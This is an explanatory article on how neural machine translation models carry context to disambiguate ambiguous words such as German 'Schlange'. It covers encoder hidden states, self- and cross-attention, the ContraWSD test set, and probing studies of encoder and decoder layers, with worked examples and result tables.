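# Where sequence models store context: encoder hidden states, attention, and what probing shows

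## How context can reach the translation of an ambiguous word

Word sense disambiguation means working out from context which meaning of an ambiguous word a writer intends. Translation makes this hard to avoid, because two meanings that share one word in German may have separate words in English. The German noun *Schlange*, for example, can mean a snake or a queue of people, and no ordinary English noun covers both, so a translator has to choose.

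A human reader works out the sense of an ambiguous word from the words around it. In *die Schlange an der Kasse* ("the queue at the till"), *Kasse* shows that *Schlange* means "queue" rather than "snake". A context word that decides the meaning in this way is called a cue. A neural machine translation model, a network trained on millions of sentence pairs, has no list of senses and no rule for finding cues. It is trained only to give high probability to the human translations in its data. Such models still choose the right sense more often than not, so information about *Kasse* must get from its position in the sentence to the point where the network produces "queue".

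*An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2018) gives practical reasons to ask where the network holds that information on the way to the translation, and which part of the network moves it. The answer matters for diagnosing translation errors and for designing models that use the context of a whole document. The possible answers depend on how the models work.

### Embeddings and hidden states

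A network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so it first replaces each word (or piece of a word, called a token) with a vector called its embedding. The embedding doesn't change from sentence to sentence, so *Schlange* has the same one whether it means "snake" or "queue".

Choi, Cho and Bengio (2016), in *Context-Dependent Word Representation for Neural Machine Translation*, examined what such a vector contains by taking a word's nearest neighbours among the embeddings and computing the main directions in which they differ. Around "notebook", one direction led to "diary" and "sketchbook", another to "laptop" and "palmtop". Around "power", one led to "authority" and the other to "microwatts". These embeddings came from a word-prediction network, but a translation model starts from the same kind of vector. The embedding holds the candidate meanings, but the information needed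 to choose between them has to come from elsewhere.

The encoder comes next. It reads the whole input and produces one hidden state per input position. A hidden state is the vector for a position after a given layer. Unlike a word's embedding, its hidden state can differ from sentence to sentence, because the encoder mixes in information from other positions. Encoders differ in how they do this.

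*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) uses a recurrent encoder made of two networks. One reads the sentence from left to right and, at each word, combines the word's embedding with the hidden state from the previous word. The other does the same from right to left. The encoder then concatenates the two states for each word, and the result summarises the words before and after it, with most emphasis on nearby ones. In *die Schlange an der Kasse*, the left-to-right network has read only *die* before it reaches *Schlange*. The cue, *Kasse*, has to come from the right-to-left network, which must carry it across *der* and *an*.

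The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, has no recurrence. Its encoder mixes positions by self-attention. From the hidden state at each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of all positions, divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights. The output for that position is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

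$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where *Q*, *K* and *V* stack the queries, keys and values of all positions and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a key. The original model ran eight of these operations in parallel in every layer. They are the attention heads, and each had its own weights and worked with vectors of 64 numbers, against 512 for a full hidden state. The layer adds the combined result to the vector already at that position, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Self-attention is therefore the only step in a Transformer encoder at which *Schlange* can receive anything from *Kasse*. It needs just one layer to do so, however far apart the words are, whereas in a recurrent encoder the number of steps grows with the distance.

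### What the decoder reads

The decoder produces the translation one token at a time. In the earliest neural translation models, the encoder compressed the entire sentence into a single vector for the decoder to use. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this was a bottleneck, so they let the decoder use all the encoder's hidden states, weighted anew for each token. For English-to-French models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations, from 0 to 100) from 17.82 to 26.75.

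What the decoder receives at output step *t* is a context vector:

$$c_t = \sum_{i} a_{ti}\, h_i$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the encoder's hidden state at source position *i*, and *a<sub>ti</sub>* is the weight of that position at step *t*. A small network scores each *h<sub>i</sub>* against the decoder's state just before step *t*, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The decoder then computes its next state from its previous state, the word it has just produced, and *c<sub>t</sub>*.

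This operation is called cross-attention, or encoder-decoder attention in older papers. The Transformer uses it too, with queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder's final layer. The same formula applies to each head, with value vectors in place of the hidden states. Tang and colleagues point out that the older recurrent design feeds a context vector only into the decoder's first layer, so the model attends to the source once per output word. A Transformer attends to the source in every decoder layer, so higher layers can use information that lower layers retrieved. Unlike the recurrent decoder, the Transformer decoder also has self-attention over the words it has already produced, with a mask that blocks later positions.

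### Three routes for the cue

Choi and colleagues noted in passing that an encoder can use all the other source words to disambiguate a word, while a decoder can also use the earlier words of the translation. So *Kasse* can influence the choice of "queue" in three ways.

The encoder may mix context into the hidden state at *Schlange*, so that the state represents something close to "queue" before the decoder starts. The decoder then only has to read that one position.

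The hidden state at *Schlange* may instead stay ambiguous, with the decoder getting the context directly from *Kasse*. When the decoder is about to translate the noun, cross-attention gives some weight to *Schlange* and some to *Kasse*, and the weighted sum of their hidden states favours "queue".

The cue may also come from the decoder's earlier output. If the translation so far reads "At the till there was a long", the words "till" and "long" make "queue" far more likely than "snake", whatever the encoder has stored. This works only if the cue's translation comes before the noun's, and in "the queue at the till" it comes after.

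All of this was possible in Bahdanau and colleagues' 2014 model. In one of their examples, the decoder seems to collect a cue. French has several words for "the", and the right one depends on the noun. When the model translated "the man" as *l'homme*, it gave weight to both "the" and "man" while producing *l'*, and they credited the correct article to this. Earlier output cannot have helped, since the model had not yet produced *homme*. But the encoder's right-to-left network had read "man" just before "the", so the hidden state at "the" may well have contained the information already, and the attention weights are compatible with either explanation.

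Researchers use two main tools to tell the routes apart. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as word sense, from the hidden states of a frozen model. An attention map is a table of attention weights, with a row for each output word and a column for each source word. If a model uses only one route, the two tools should show the following.

| How the cue arrives | Probe on the noun's encoder hidden state | Attention while the decoder translates the noun |
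| --- | --- | --- |
| The encoder mixes it into the noun | Finds the intended sense | Cross-attention can rest on the noun alone |
| The decoder collects it from the source | Does no better than on the embedding | Cross-attention gives real weight to the cue |
| The decoder takes it from earlier output | Does no better than on the embedding | Cross-attention can rest on the noun; decoder self-attention goes to the earlier words |

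The embedding is the right baseline for the probe because it is the same in every sentence. A classifier given only the embedding of *Schlange* can at best learn which sense is most frequent and predict that sense every time. A probe on the decoder's hidden state is less useful here because all the routes end there, so it should find the sense whichever route the context takes.

A model can use several routes at once, and researchers have disagreed about how much each contributes. Tang and colleagues initially hypothesized that the decoder collects the context, so they expected cross-attention to give more weight to context words when the noun was ambiguous. Researchers also disagreed about the encoder. Marvin and Koehn (2018) found too little context in its hidden states, but *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019) reports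 that they contain plenty.

### An example with two numbers

The routes are easier to compare with example vectors. Suppose every vector has two numbers, the first for "snake" and the second for "queue". The embedding of *Schlange* is (1, 1), which favours neither meaning, and that of the cue *Kasse* is (0, 2). We ignore the other words, the separate heads and the query, key and value transformations, and assume that attention averages the two words' vectors.

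Say that self-attention in the encoder, working on the position of *Schlange*, gives weight 0.2 to the noun itself and 0.8 to *Kasse*. The noun's new hidden state is

0.2 × (1, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 2) = (0.2, 1.8)

which clearly favours "queue". The decoder can now read mostly the noun, with weight 0.9. If the remaining 0.1 goes to *Kasse*, still at (0, 2), the context vector is (0.18, 1.82).

Now take away the encoder's mixing, so that *Schlange* reaches the decoder as (1, 1). With cross-attention weights of 0.6 on the noun and 0.4 on the cue, the decoder gets

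0.6 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 2) = (0.6, 1.4)

and "queue" wins again, by less. A probe on the noun would succeed in the first case and fail in the second, just as the table above predicts, and the attention maps would differ as well.

It is worth working out the other two combinations, because they show how an attention map can mislead.

| | Decoder weights 0.9 noun, 0.1 cue | Decoder weights 0.6 noun, 0.4 cue |
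| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder mixes in the cue | (0.18, 1.82) | (0.12, 1.88) |
| Encoder does not mix | (0.9, 1.1) | (0.6, 1.4) |

In the bottom left cell, the decoder gives nine tenths of its attention to an ambiguous vector, but the remaining tenth is enough to decide the translation. An attention map with most of its weight on the noun therefore doesn't prove that the encoder resolved the ambiguity. In the top right cell, the cue gets a weight of 0.4 but has little effect because the noun's own vector already determines the translation. The numbers are invented, and real models have hundreds of dimensions, but their attention maps are ambiguous in the same way because the effect of a weight depends on the vector it multiplies.

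If we replace *Kasse* with *giftig* ("venomous"), whose vector is (2, 0), and keep the encoder weights at 0.2 and 0.8, the noun's hidden state becomes (1.8, 0.2), and the translation should be "snake". The noun now has the opposite sense, although the weights are the same. Someone who saw only the weights could tell that the second word mattered to *Schlange*, but not which sense it favored.

Attention weights route information between vectors but don't store it. The parameters that produce queries and keys are fixed after training, but the model computes new attention weights for every input, and in cross-attention for every output word. Each weight determines how much of a vector moves to another position. The layer then adds up the weighted vectors and passes on the sum, not the weights, so whatever later layers can use about the sense of *Schlange* has to be in a vector.

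A Transformer's encoder also uses attention to mix in context, so the common question "encoder or attention?" is slightly off. It is more accurate to ask where and when the mixing happens. It can happen at the noun's own position before the decoder has produced anything, so that the result stays the same for every output word. Or it can happen in the decoder, at the step where the noun's translation is due, and then the result can depend on what the model has already written.

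Choi and colleagues moved the mixing to before the encoder. They reasoned that a recurrent network wastes capacity on sorting out word senses, so they transformed all the source embeddings, averaged the results, turned the average into a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplied each embedding by the mask. Dimensions that don't fit the sentence shrink towards zero before the recurrent network reads the word. They also applied masks to the embeddings of the output words. Together, the masks added about 2 BLEU points from English to French and 1 to 2 from English to German. That is a sizeable gain, but BLEU measures the whole translation, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from better word senses.

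### Which systems still have an encoder

Most new translation systems have no separate encoder. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that large language models were the predominant approach in the 2025 round of the field's main shared task, while six outside teams and one entry from the organisers used an encoder-decoder design. Of the 15 models that Qian and Scherrer (2026) compared in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, eleven were decoder-only and three had an encoder (Google's T5Gemma and two versions of Meta's NLLB). Google does not disclose the design of the last, Google Translate. Meta's system for 1,600 languages, which Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) present in *Omnilingual MT*, comes in encoder-decoder and decoder-only versions.

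In a decoder-only model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at *Schlange* in *die Schlange an der Kasse* cannot contain the cue *Kasse*, which comes later.

The newest encoder-decoder models separate the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention less sharply. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) merged the two: each decoder layer puts the encoder's hidden states and the decoder's own into one list and applies a single softmax to all of them. The weights on the source no longer add up to 1, because source words share the total with words already produced, and a reader of attention maps has to allow for that. The merger lowered an average benchmark score of 47.8 by about 0.3 points. Restricting cross-attention to one decoder layer in six lowered it by 1.3, which suggests that frequent access to the source helps even when a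 strong encoder has already processed it.

### The ContraWSD test set

Researchers need many sentences in which the right sense is known to study this. Much of the work on German has used ContraWSD, a test set introduced in *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Sense Embeddings* (Rios, Mascarell and Sennrich, 2017). Rios and colleagues listed German nouns with clearly distinct translations, cleaned the list by hand, and collected sentences containing these nouns from large bodies of translated text. They also grouped interchangeable translations, so that for *Schlange*, "line" and "queue" form one cluster and "snake" and "serpent" another. A program then swapped words from the other clusters into each human translation to make wrong versions, called contrastive translations. For example, one human translation has a traveller getting "in the line for Extranjeros",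 and its contrastive translations replace "line" with "snake" or "serpent".

In this test, the model assigns a probability to the human translation and to each contrastive one, without translating anything itself. Its answer counts as correct only if it gives the human translation the highest probability.

Rios and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts. They used only nouns, and left out those whose grammatical gender gives the meaning away, such as *der Leiter* (leader) and *die Leiter* (ladder). They also dropped word forms with only one meaning, such as the plural *Schulden*, which always means debts, although the singular *Schuld* can mean debt or guilt. They included up to 100 sentences for every sense, even rare ones, so that always choosing the most frequent sense does no better than random guessing. The German-English part covers 84 senses, with an average of 3.5 contrastive translations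 per sentence. Its size varies between papers, from 7,243 sentences in the original evaluation to 7,359 in the 2019 paper by Tang and colleagues.

The recurrent model that Rios and colleagues tested in 2017 got 71% right, against about 96% for a human judge on a small sample. The human score is below 100% partly because some sentences contain no cue. In *Sehen Sie die Muster?*, for example, *Muster* can mean patterns or examples, and only the surrounding text would show which. The model's accuracy was 98% for senses that occurred more than 10,000 times in training and 31% for those that occurred 20 times or fewer. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model never learned the sense properly, rather than that the cue failed to reach the translation.

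Choosing among finished translations is also easier than producing one. A year later, Tang and colleagues had two models translate the ContraWSD sentences and checked how each translated the ambiguous noun. Their Transformer scored 90.3% on the original test and 82.3% on its own translations, while their recurrent model scored 84.0% and 76.3%. Part of the gap arose because the automatic check missed some correct translations. Manual correction raised the translation scores to 85.5% for the Transformer and 80.2% for the recurrent model.

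When a model scores a finished translation, it predicts each word using the human translator's preceding words, not its own. In the passport example, "passport" and "got in the" come before the disputed noun, so the model could get the cue from them even if the encoder had mixed no context into its hidden states. The words after the noun also count towards the probability, so "for Extranjeros", which is an odd way to continue after "snake", can lower the score of the wrong translation. ContraWSD accuracy therefore measures whether the context had its effect by any route, and probes, attention maps or direct interventions are needed to find out which.

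## Probing encoder layers for word sense

If an encoder mixes *Kasse* into the position of *Schlange*, a classifier that gets only the hidden state at *Schlange* should be able to tell the queue from the snake. Researchers who test this follow much the same steps:

1. Freeze a trained translation model, so that the experiment can't change its hidden states.
2. Run it on sentences with a known sense for the ambiguous word, and save that word's vector after every encoder layer. If the model splits the word into several tokens, add up or average their vectors.
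3. For each layer, train a small classifier on most of the saved vectors to predict the sense.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining vectors.
5. Repeat the training and the measurement with the word's embedding, which contains no context, and plot accuracy from the embedding up to the top layer.

The simplest probe is linear. For every sense *s* it has a vector of weights *w<sub>s</sub>* and a constant *b<sub>s</sub>*, which training sets, and it predicts the sense with the highest score:

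$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s}\,\left(w_s \cdot h_\ell + b_s\right)$$

where *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the word's hidden state after layer *ℓ*. In the earlier example with two numbers, it would only have to check which number in the noun's hidden state is larger.

When a probe predicts a word's sense more accurately from a layer's hidden state than from the word's embedding, the improvement almost certainly comes from context mixing, the flow of information from other positions into the word's own. A Transformer also adds a signal for the word's position in the sentence, but position is rarely much help in identifying sense. A rise in accuracy at a given layer therefore shows where contextual information about the sense reaches the word's position.

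This only works if the researcher knows which position to look at. A speaker's gender, for instance, may be audible anywhere in a recording. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) therefore uses a probe with one trainable query, which attends over all the encoder's hidden states much as a decoder's cross-attention does. Such a probe wouldn't suit word sense, because it could read the cue from *Kasse* itself, and its success wouldn't show whether the encoder had moved any information to *Schlange*.

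### Four English words

In *Exploring Word Sense Disambiguation Abilities of Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Marvin and Koehn (2018) say they were the first to look for word senses in the hidden states of a translation network. They trained four recurrent English-to-French models on about 2.1 million sentence pairs. The models differed only in the number of encoder layers, from one to four, and translated about equally well, with BLEU scores between 23.71 and 23.94.

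Marvin and Koehn took 426 sentences containing "right", "like", "last" or "case" and labelled the word's sense in each by hand. "Like", for example, had four senses: being similar, introducing speech (as in "We were like, what do we do?"), enjoying, and asking for something. They dropped 16 sentences where the sense was unclear, ran the other 410 through all four models, and saved the word's hidden state from the top encoder layer of each.

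They first checked whether the hidden states clustered by sense. They projected each state onto the two directions in which the states varied most and calculated two indices. The Dunn index is the smallest distance between the centres of two senses divided by the largest distance between two points of the same sense, so it is high when the senses form tight, separate groups. The Davies-Bouldin index is low when they do. It pairs each sense with the one it overlaps most, adds how far the points of each spread around their centre, divides the sum by the distance between the two centres, and averages the results over all senses. If deeper encoders separated senses better, the Dunn index should have risen with the number of layers and the Davies-Bouldin index should have fallen. Neither showed a trend, and neither did the accuracy with which the models translated "like" and "right".

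Marvin and Koehn recognised that the two main directions may have little to do with word sense, so they also trained a linear classifier on the full hidden states, using 80% of the sentences for training and 20% for testing. Its mean accuracy was 0.76 for the one-layer encoder, 0.88 for two layers, 0.85 for three and 0.74 for four.

Those numbers are less impressive when compared with guessing. The paper has no embedding baseline, but we can calculate one from its sense counts, because a probe on the embedding can at best choose a word's most common sense every time. For "last", that choice is right in 91 of 97 sentences.

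| Word | Usable sentences | Always choosing the commonest sense | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | 75 | 28% | 44% | 63% | 56% | 44% |
| like | 168 | 77% | 88% | 91% | 94% | 94% |
| last | 97 | 94% | 84% | 100% | 95% | 84% |
| case | 70 | 66% | 79% | 86% | 79% | 57% |

The probes did beat guessing for "right", the only word with fairly balanced senses, and for "like". But for "last", the probes on the one-layer and four-layer encoders did worse than someone who ignores the sentence altogether, and so did the four-layer probe for "case". Over all 410 sentences, choosing the commonest sense of each word gives 70%, which is not far below the mean of 0.74 for the four-layer encoder. (The printed means are also slightly off. Averaging the four words gives 0.74, 0.85, 0.81 and 0.70, though the order of the encoders stays the same.)

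The test sets were also tiny. A fifth of 70 sentences is 14, so one sentence changes the accuracy for "case" by 7 points, and the fall from 86% to 57% is a difference of four sentences. The rounded accuracies fit test sets of 16, 19, 34 and 14 sentences. If those sizes are right, the probe classified 72 of 83 sentences correctly on the best encoder and 63 on the worst, compared with about 58 for guessing. A different random split could easily have changed the order of the encoders.

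Marvin and Koehn took their results as a hint that encoders don't mix in enough context, and suggested that the decoder might do the disambiguation instead. They called the study preliminary and listed the small sample among its limitations. I think that caution was right, because an encoder could have produced these numbers whether it mixes in a lot of context or only a little.

### Fifty thousand yes-or-no questions

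A year later, Tang and colleagues ran a probe with about a hundred times as much data, using sentences from ContraWSD. Their classifier takes the noun's vector and the embedding of one candidate translation, and predicts whether the translation is correct rather than naming the sense. This lets a single classifier learn from all the nouns at once. For example, *Schlange* in *die Schlange an der Kasse* is a correct instance when paired with "queue" and an incorrect one when paired with "snake".

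The classifier has one hidden layer of 512 units:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W\,[h_{\text{noun}};\, e_{\text{candidate}}] + b\right)$$

The square brackets join the two 512-number vectors into one of 1,024 numbers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A final layer classifies *z* as "correct" or "incorrect". The hidden layer is needed to let the two vectors interact. A purely linear classifier would add a score for the noun's vector to a score for the candidate, so a hidden state that raised the score of "queue" would raise the score of "snake" equally, and the candidates would rank in the same order in every sentence.

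The German-English part has 50,792 instances from 7,359 sentences, and the German-French part has 43,268 instances from 6,746 sentences. Tang and colleagues chose 5,000 instances at random for testing and 5,000 for development, and trained on the rest. Because they chose instances rather than whole sentences, the same sentence could appear in both training and testing, which may inflate the scores. They trained every classifier ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

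The study probed two kinds of translation model, a Transformer with six encoder layers and a recurrent model with three pairs of layers, each with one layer reading forwards and one backwards. For German-English, word-sense accuracy from the embeddings was 63.2% with the Transformer and 63.1% with the recurrent model. Accuracy from the hidden states at the top of the encoder was 97.2% with the Transformer and 94.2% with the recurrent model.

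These percentages are accuracies on yes-or-no questions, so they aren't comparable with ContraWSD accuracy. Each sentence yields about seven instances, so if errors were independent, a probe with 97.2% accuracy would get all seven right in about 82% of sentences. Errors probably cluster in hard sentences, which would make the real figure higher, but there is still more room for improvement than 97.2% suggests.

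Most of the gain comes in the first layer. Accuracy is 63% to 69% for the embeddings and roughly 90% or above from the first layer on. The Transformer's accuracy rises at every layer, but its five later layers together add only a few points.

The first recurrent layer reads only forwards, so it can't use *Kasse* when it encodes the earlier word *Schlange*. Even so, it did well across the test set, and in every pair of layers the forward one was more accurate than the backward one. Tang and colleagues suggest that German sentences contain more useful cues before the noun than after it. This is plausible, since German adjectives come before their nouns (*eine giftige Schlange*), but the researchers didn't check where the cues were. Accuracy also rose with depth among both the forward layers and the backward layers.

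### The disagreement about depth

Tang and colleagues found that higher layers hold more information about word sense, but Marvin and Koehn found that they don't. Tang and colleagues point to two differences between the studies. They had about 40,000 training instances, while Marvin and Koehn had 426 sentences in all. They also compared layers within one network, while Marvin and Koehn compared separate networks.

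The small sample alone could explain why Marvin and Koehn found no trend. Tang and colleagues' curves rise by only a few points from the first layer to the sixth. With 83 test sentences and an accuracy around 80%, a score has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, so Marvin and Koehn would probably have missed a rise that small.

I'd put at least as much weight on the use of separate networks, because comparing them answers a different question from comparing the layers of one encoder. The decoder reads only the encoder's top layer, so training pushes that layer to supply the word-sense information the decoder needs, whether the encoder has one layer or four. Comparing the top layers of the two encoders can show whether the deeper one supplies more of this information, though their almost identical BLEU scores give little reason to expect that it would. Comparing the layers of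 a single encoder shows where the context comes in. An encoder can therefore gain information at every layer even if a shallower one, trained separately, ends up with an equally good top layer.

The test words differed too. ContraWSD contains only nouns with clearly distinct translations, while "like" and "right" can each be several parts of speech and have overlapping senses. Nobody seems to have run both designs on the same words, which would show how much each difference matters.

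### How much the decoder adds

Tang and colleagues also probed the decoder. They forced each model to produce the human translation, saved the state of the last decoder layer at the step for producing the noun's translation, and gave it to the classifier in place of the encoder's hidden state. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre later corrected a bug in the code that generated the decoder states, so there are two sets of results, the original and the one in *Erratum to Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*.

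| Probe accuracy (%) | German-English, recurrent | German-English, Transformer | German-French, recurrent | German-French, Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 63.1 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Encoder, top layer | 94.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
| Decoder, as first published | 97.9 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 91.6 |
| Decoder, corrected | 97.5 | 98.3 | 95.1 | 96.9 |

Tang and colleagues originally reported that the Transformer's decoder was six points worse than its encoder. They found this curious and suggested that a decoder state also has to hold other information, which might confuse the classifier. They also concluded that collecting context through cross-attention or from earlier output "is not essential" for disambiguation. After the correction, the decoder beat the encoder in all four comparisons. The revised paper replaces the earlier conclusion with a milder one, that encoders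 do most of the disambiguation. The online record of the 2019 paper still has the old abstract, in which the decoder's effect depends on the architecture, so a reader could easily take the outdated result as current.

The decoder improves word-sense accuracy less than the encoder does, but its contribution is not negligible. In the German-English Transformer, the encoder raises probe accuracy by 34 percentage points over the embedding, to 97.2%, and the decoder adds another 1.1 points. Since the decoder could add at most 2.8 points, comparing errors is fairer. The encoder removes 92% of the errors that a probe on the embedding makes, and the decoder removes 39% of the rest. For the recurrent model, the figures are 84% and 57%.

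The 57% overstates the decoder's contribution, though, because the recurrent encoder's score of 94.2% comes from its last backward layer alone. When Tang and colleagues joined the forward and backward states, accuracy rose to 96.8%, so the decoder, at 97.5%, removes only 22% of the remaining errors. For German-French, the joined states reach 95.7%, better than the decoder's 95.1%. Tang and colleagues caution that joining doubles the vector's length, which gives the classifier more features to use. I'd still trust the joined figures more as a measure of what the encoder supplies, because a translation decoder normally has both directions available.

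In the Machine Translation Weekly blog post *Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Jindřich Libovický points out that the decoder was also given the opening words of the human translation, which can reveal the sense. He suspects that summing the vectors of a split word makes this problem worse. If the model splits "serpent" into "ser" and "pent", it has already received "ser" as input by the time it is about to produce "pent". A sum that includes this later state therefore contains part of the correct translation, though we don't know how often this happened.

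The bug turned out to be the better explanation for the 91.2%. The same post also offers a reasonable one, that the decoder might do badly because its last layer is already dealing with the ambiguities of the target language.

The decoder's advantage is therefore uncertain, and it isn't large to begin with. The encoder's result is more reliable because its hidden states can't contain anything from the translation. Even Tang has described the balance between the two in different ways. In the abstract of the doctoral thesis *Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Tang writes that word senses are better learned in the decoder's hidden states, while morphology and negation are better modelled in the encoder's. That also fits the corrected numbers, since it is about which states score highest, while the claim about "most of the work" is about which step brings the largest gain.

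### Translating from the encoder's layers

Ambiguous nouns make up a small part of any text. *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers* (Xu, van Genabith and colleagues, 2020) looks at all words and sets a harder task, in which the probe has to produce the exact translation from the whole vocabulary.

Researchers froze an English-German Transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers and reused its output classifier, which turns a decoder state into a probability for every token. For each layer, they trained a 512-by-512 linear map that converts the hidden states into a form this classifier can use. Decoder layers need only this map, because each decoder position has one next token to predict.

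Encoder states come in the order of the source sentence, so Xu and colleagues had to match them with the words of the translation. The model has 48 cross-attention maps, one for each of the eight heads in its six decoder layers. Xu and colleagues learned a weight for each map and added them up into a single map *A*. Multiplying the encoder states *E* by this map gives a weighted average of source positions for each target token:

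$$T_E = A^{\top} E$$

They also tested each decoder layer with either its self-attention or its cross-attention switched off, leaving the layers below intact. The drop in accuracy measures how much that operation contributes at that layer.

| Layer | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder layer without self-attention | Decoder layer without cross-attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 40.7% | 13.7% | | |
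| 1 | 41.9% | 20.5% | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 26.1% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| 3 | 45.5% | 34.1% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 47.1% | 55.0% | 39.4% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 48.4% | 66.1% | 62.6% | 55.8% |
| 6 | 49.2% | 70.8% | 70.1% | 69.0% |

The source embeddings alone gave the right token 40.7% of the time. This is unsurprising, because many words have one usual translation and don't need context. Each encoder layer then added 0.9 to 1.9 points, far less than the jump that Tang and colleagues saw at the first layer. One likely reason is that context changes the translation of only some words, so even a large gain on ambiguous nouns would hardly show in the total.

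The embedding baseline also isn't free of context here. The map *A* averages over several source positions, so in the German example the vector for "queue" may already contain a little of *Kasse*. The frozen model also computed those attention weights with all its layers, and with the human translation as the decoder's input. A mixture of two source embeddings is already a form of context, even though, as Xu and colleagues point out, the maps only provide the matching and carry no decoder states into the probe. The encoder's gain of 8.5 points may therefore be an underestimate.

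Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They fed encoder states through the trained map and the output classifier without any attention map, so each source position had to produce a translation by itself. The output kept the word order of the source, and its BLEU score was only 13.45, against 33.26 for the complete model. But BLEU-1, which counts matching single words in any order, reached 48.6 against 62.0. Embeddings alone had a BLEU-1 of 33.1, so the encoder layers added 15.5 points here. The comparison with the earlier experiment is loose because the measures differ, but this is what we'd expect if the attention map had been supplying some of the context in the earlier experiment.

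As a baseline, they also probed an encoder with random weights. The probe's accuracy was 23.66% at both the embedding and the top layer. The rise in accuracy with the trained encoder therefore reflects what the encoder learned, not just the effect of stacking layers.

Up to the third layer, the decoder's states predict the next token less well than the encoder's embeddings do. Accuracy then jumps by 21 points at the fourth layer, where removing cross-attention lowers it by 20 points and removing self-attention lowers it by 16. By the sixth layer, removing either has little effect. The decoder's final lead of 21.6 points over the encoder is much larger than the 1.1 points that Tang and colleagues measured, but predicting the exact next token depends on word order, grammar and phrasing as well as sense. An encoder's states may well encode that *Schlange* means "queue" without indicating whether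 the translation will have "queue" or "line" at that point. A Czech-English model gave similar accuracy curves.

Xu and colleagues reasoned that if the encoder already does part of the translating, layers could be moved to it from the decoder. With ten encoder layers and two decoder layers, the model decoded 2.3 times as fast as the original, and its BLEU score rose from 27.96 to 28.47. With eleven encoder layers and one decoder layer, the score fell to 27.02, so one decoder layer was too few here. In the two-layer decoder, the layers also relied more heavily on the source, and switching off cross-attention in the second lowered the score by 28 points.

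*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related method to a decoder-only model, which processes the source and produces the translation in one stack of layers. It compares the vectors that enter and leave each feed-forward network with the vectors the model uses to score output words. For 100 English-Chinese examples, the incoming vectors had almost no similarity to the source word through layer 14. The similarity fell again from layer 25 to layer 31, as the model began to produce the translation. The comparison uses no trained map between the two kinds of vector, so a similarity near zero may only mean that the early layers hold the source word in another form.

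### Probes since 2025

*Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (Ma, Pastells and colleagues, 2025) probed three pretrained translation models for a choice that depends on context much as word sense does. English uses the passive for all sorts of events, but the common Chinese passive with *bei* suggests that something unpleasant has happened. It suits "Lisi was beaten" but sounds odd in "I was praised by my teacher". A translator therefore has to look at the event to decide between passive and active.

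Ma and colleagues trained a linear probe on each encoder and decoder layer to predict which of the two options a human translator had chosen. In the two larger models, NLLB-600M and mBART50, deeper encoder layers tended to do better, while the decoder layers did about equally well. In the smaller OPUS-MT, the third of six encoder layers did best. So in the larger models, the encoder again seems to accumulate context from layer to layer. But the test set had only 45 of the 225 sentences, so a single sentence changes accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, and small differences between layers are not meaningful.

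They then trained the models further on examples of good usage. In sentences where the human translator had used the active voice, NLLB-600M correctly avoided *bei* 35.6% of the time before this training and 59.3% afterward. The accuracy of its encoder probes hardly changed, while that of its decoder probes rose by about 4.5%. It looks as though the encoder had much of the necessary information from the start and the decoder learned to use it better. I'd like to see this repeated with a larger test set.

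Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, examined the encoder of the same NLLB model using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. Words for the same concept in different languages had an average similarity of 0.35 after the first of the encoder's 12 layers. The average peaked at 0.86 in the second-to-last layer and dropped to 0.80 in the last. Different concepts moved apart most sharply around the middle of the encoder. So the upper layers largely organise words by meaning. But Mathewson gave the model each word either alone or in the same sentence frame, and neither provides context that could distinguish between two senses of a word.

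In the most careful recent test of word sense in context, Shuvo, Antor and colleagues (*Pole or Vector?*, 2026) probed five pretrained text encoders, none of which translates. They studied an ambiguity in Bangla, where certain verbs can lose their own meaning after another verb. *Phela* means "throw", but after "eat" it can mean that someone ate everything up. They wrote or collected 1,044 pairs of sentences, such as "the boy ate up all the rice" and "the boy ate the banana and threw the peel on the road", which both use *phela*. They trained linear probes on the ambiguous verb's hidden state at each layer, and kept the first verbs of the test sentences out of training.

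The probes were 93% to 97% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was already at least 88% by the second layer, which resembles the early jump in Tang and colleagues' curves. But when Shuvo and colleagues ran the same probes on copies of the encoders with random weights, accuracy was still 71% to 75%. In most of their pairs, the form of the word just before *phela* reveals the answer. On sentences from real texts, a rule that checks only this form was right 99.5% of the time.

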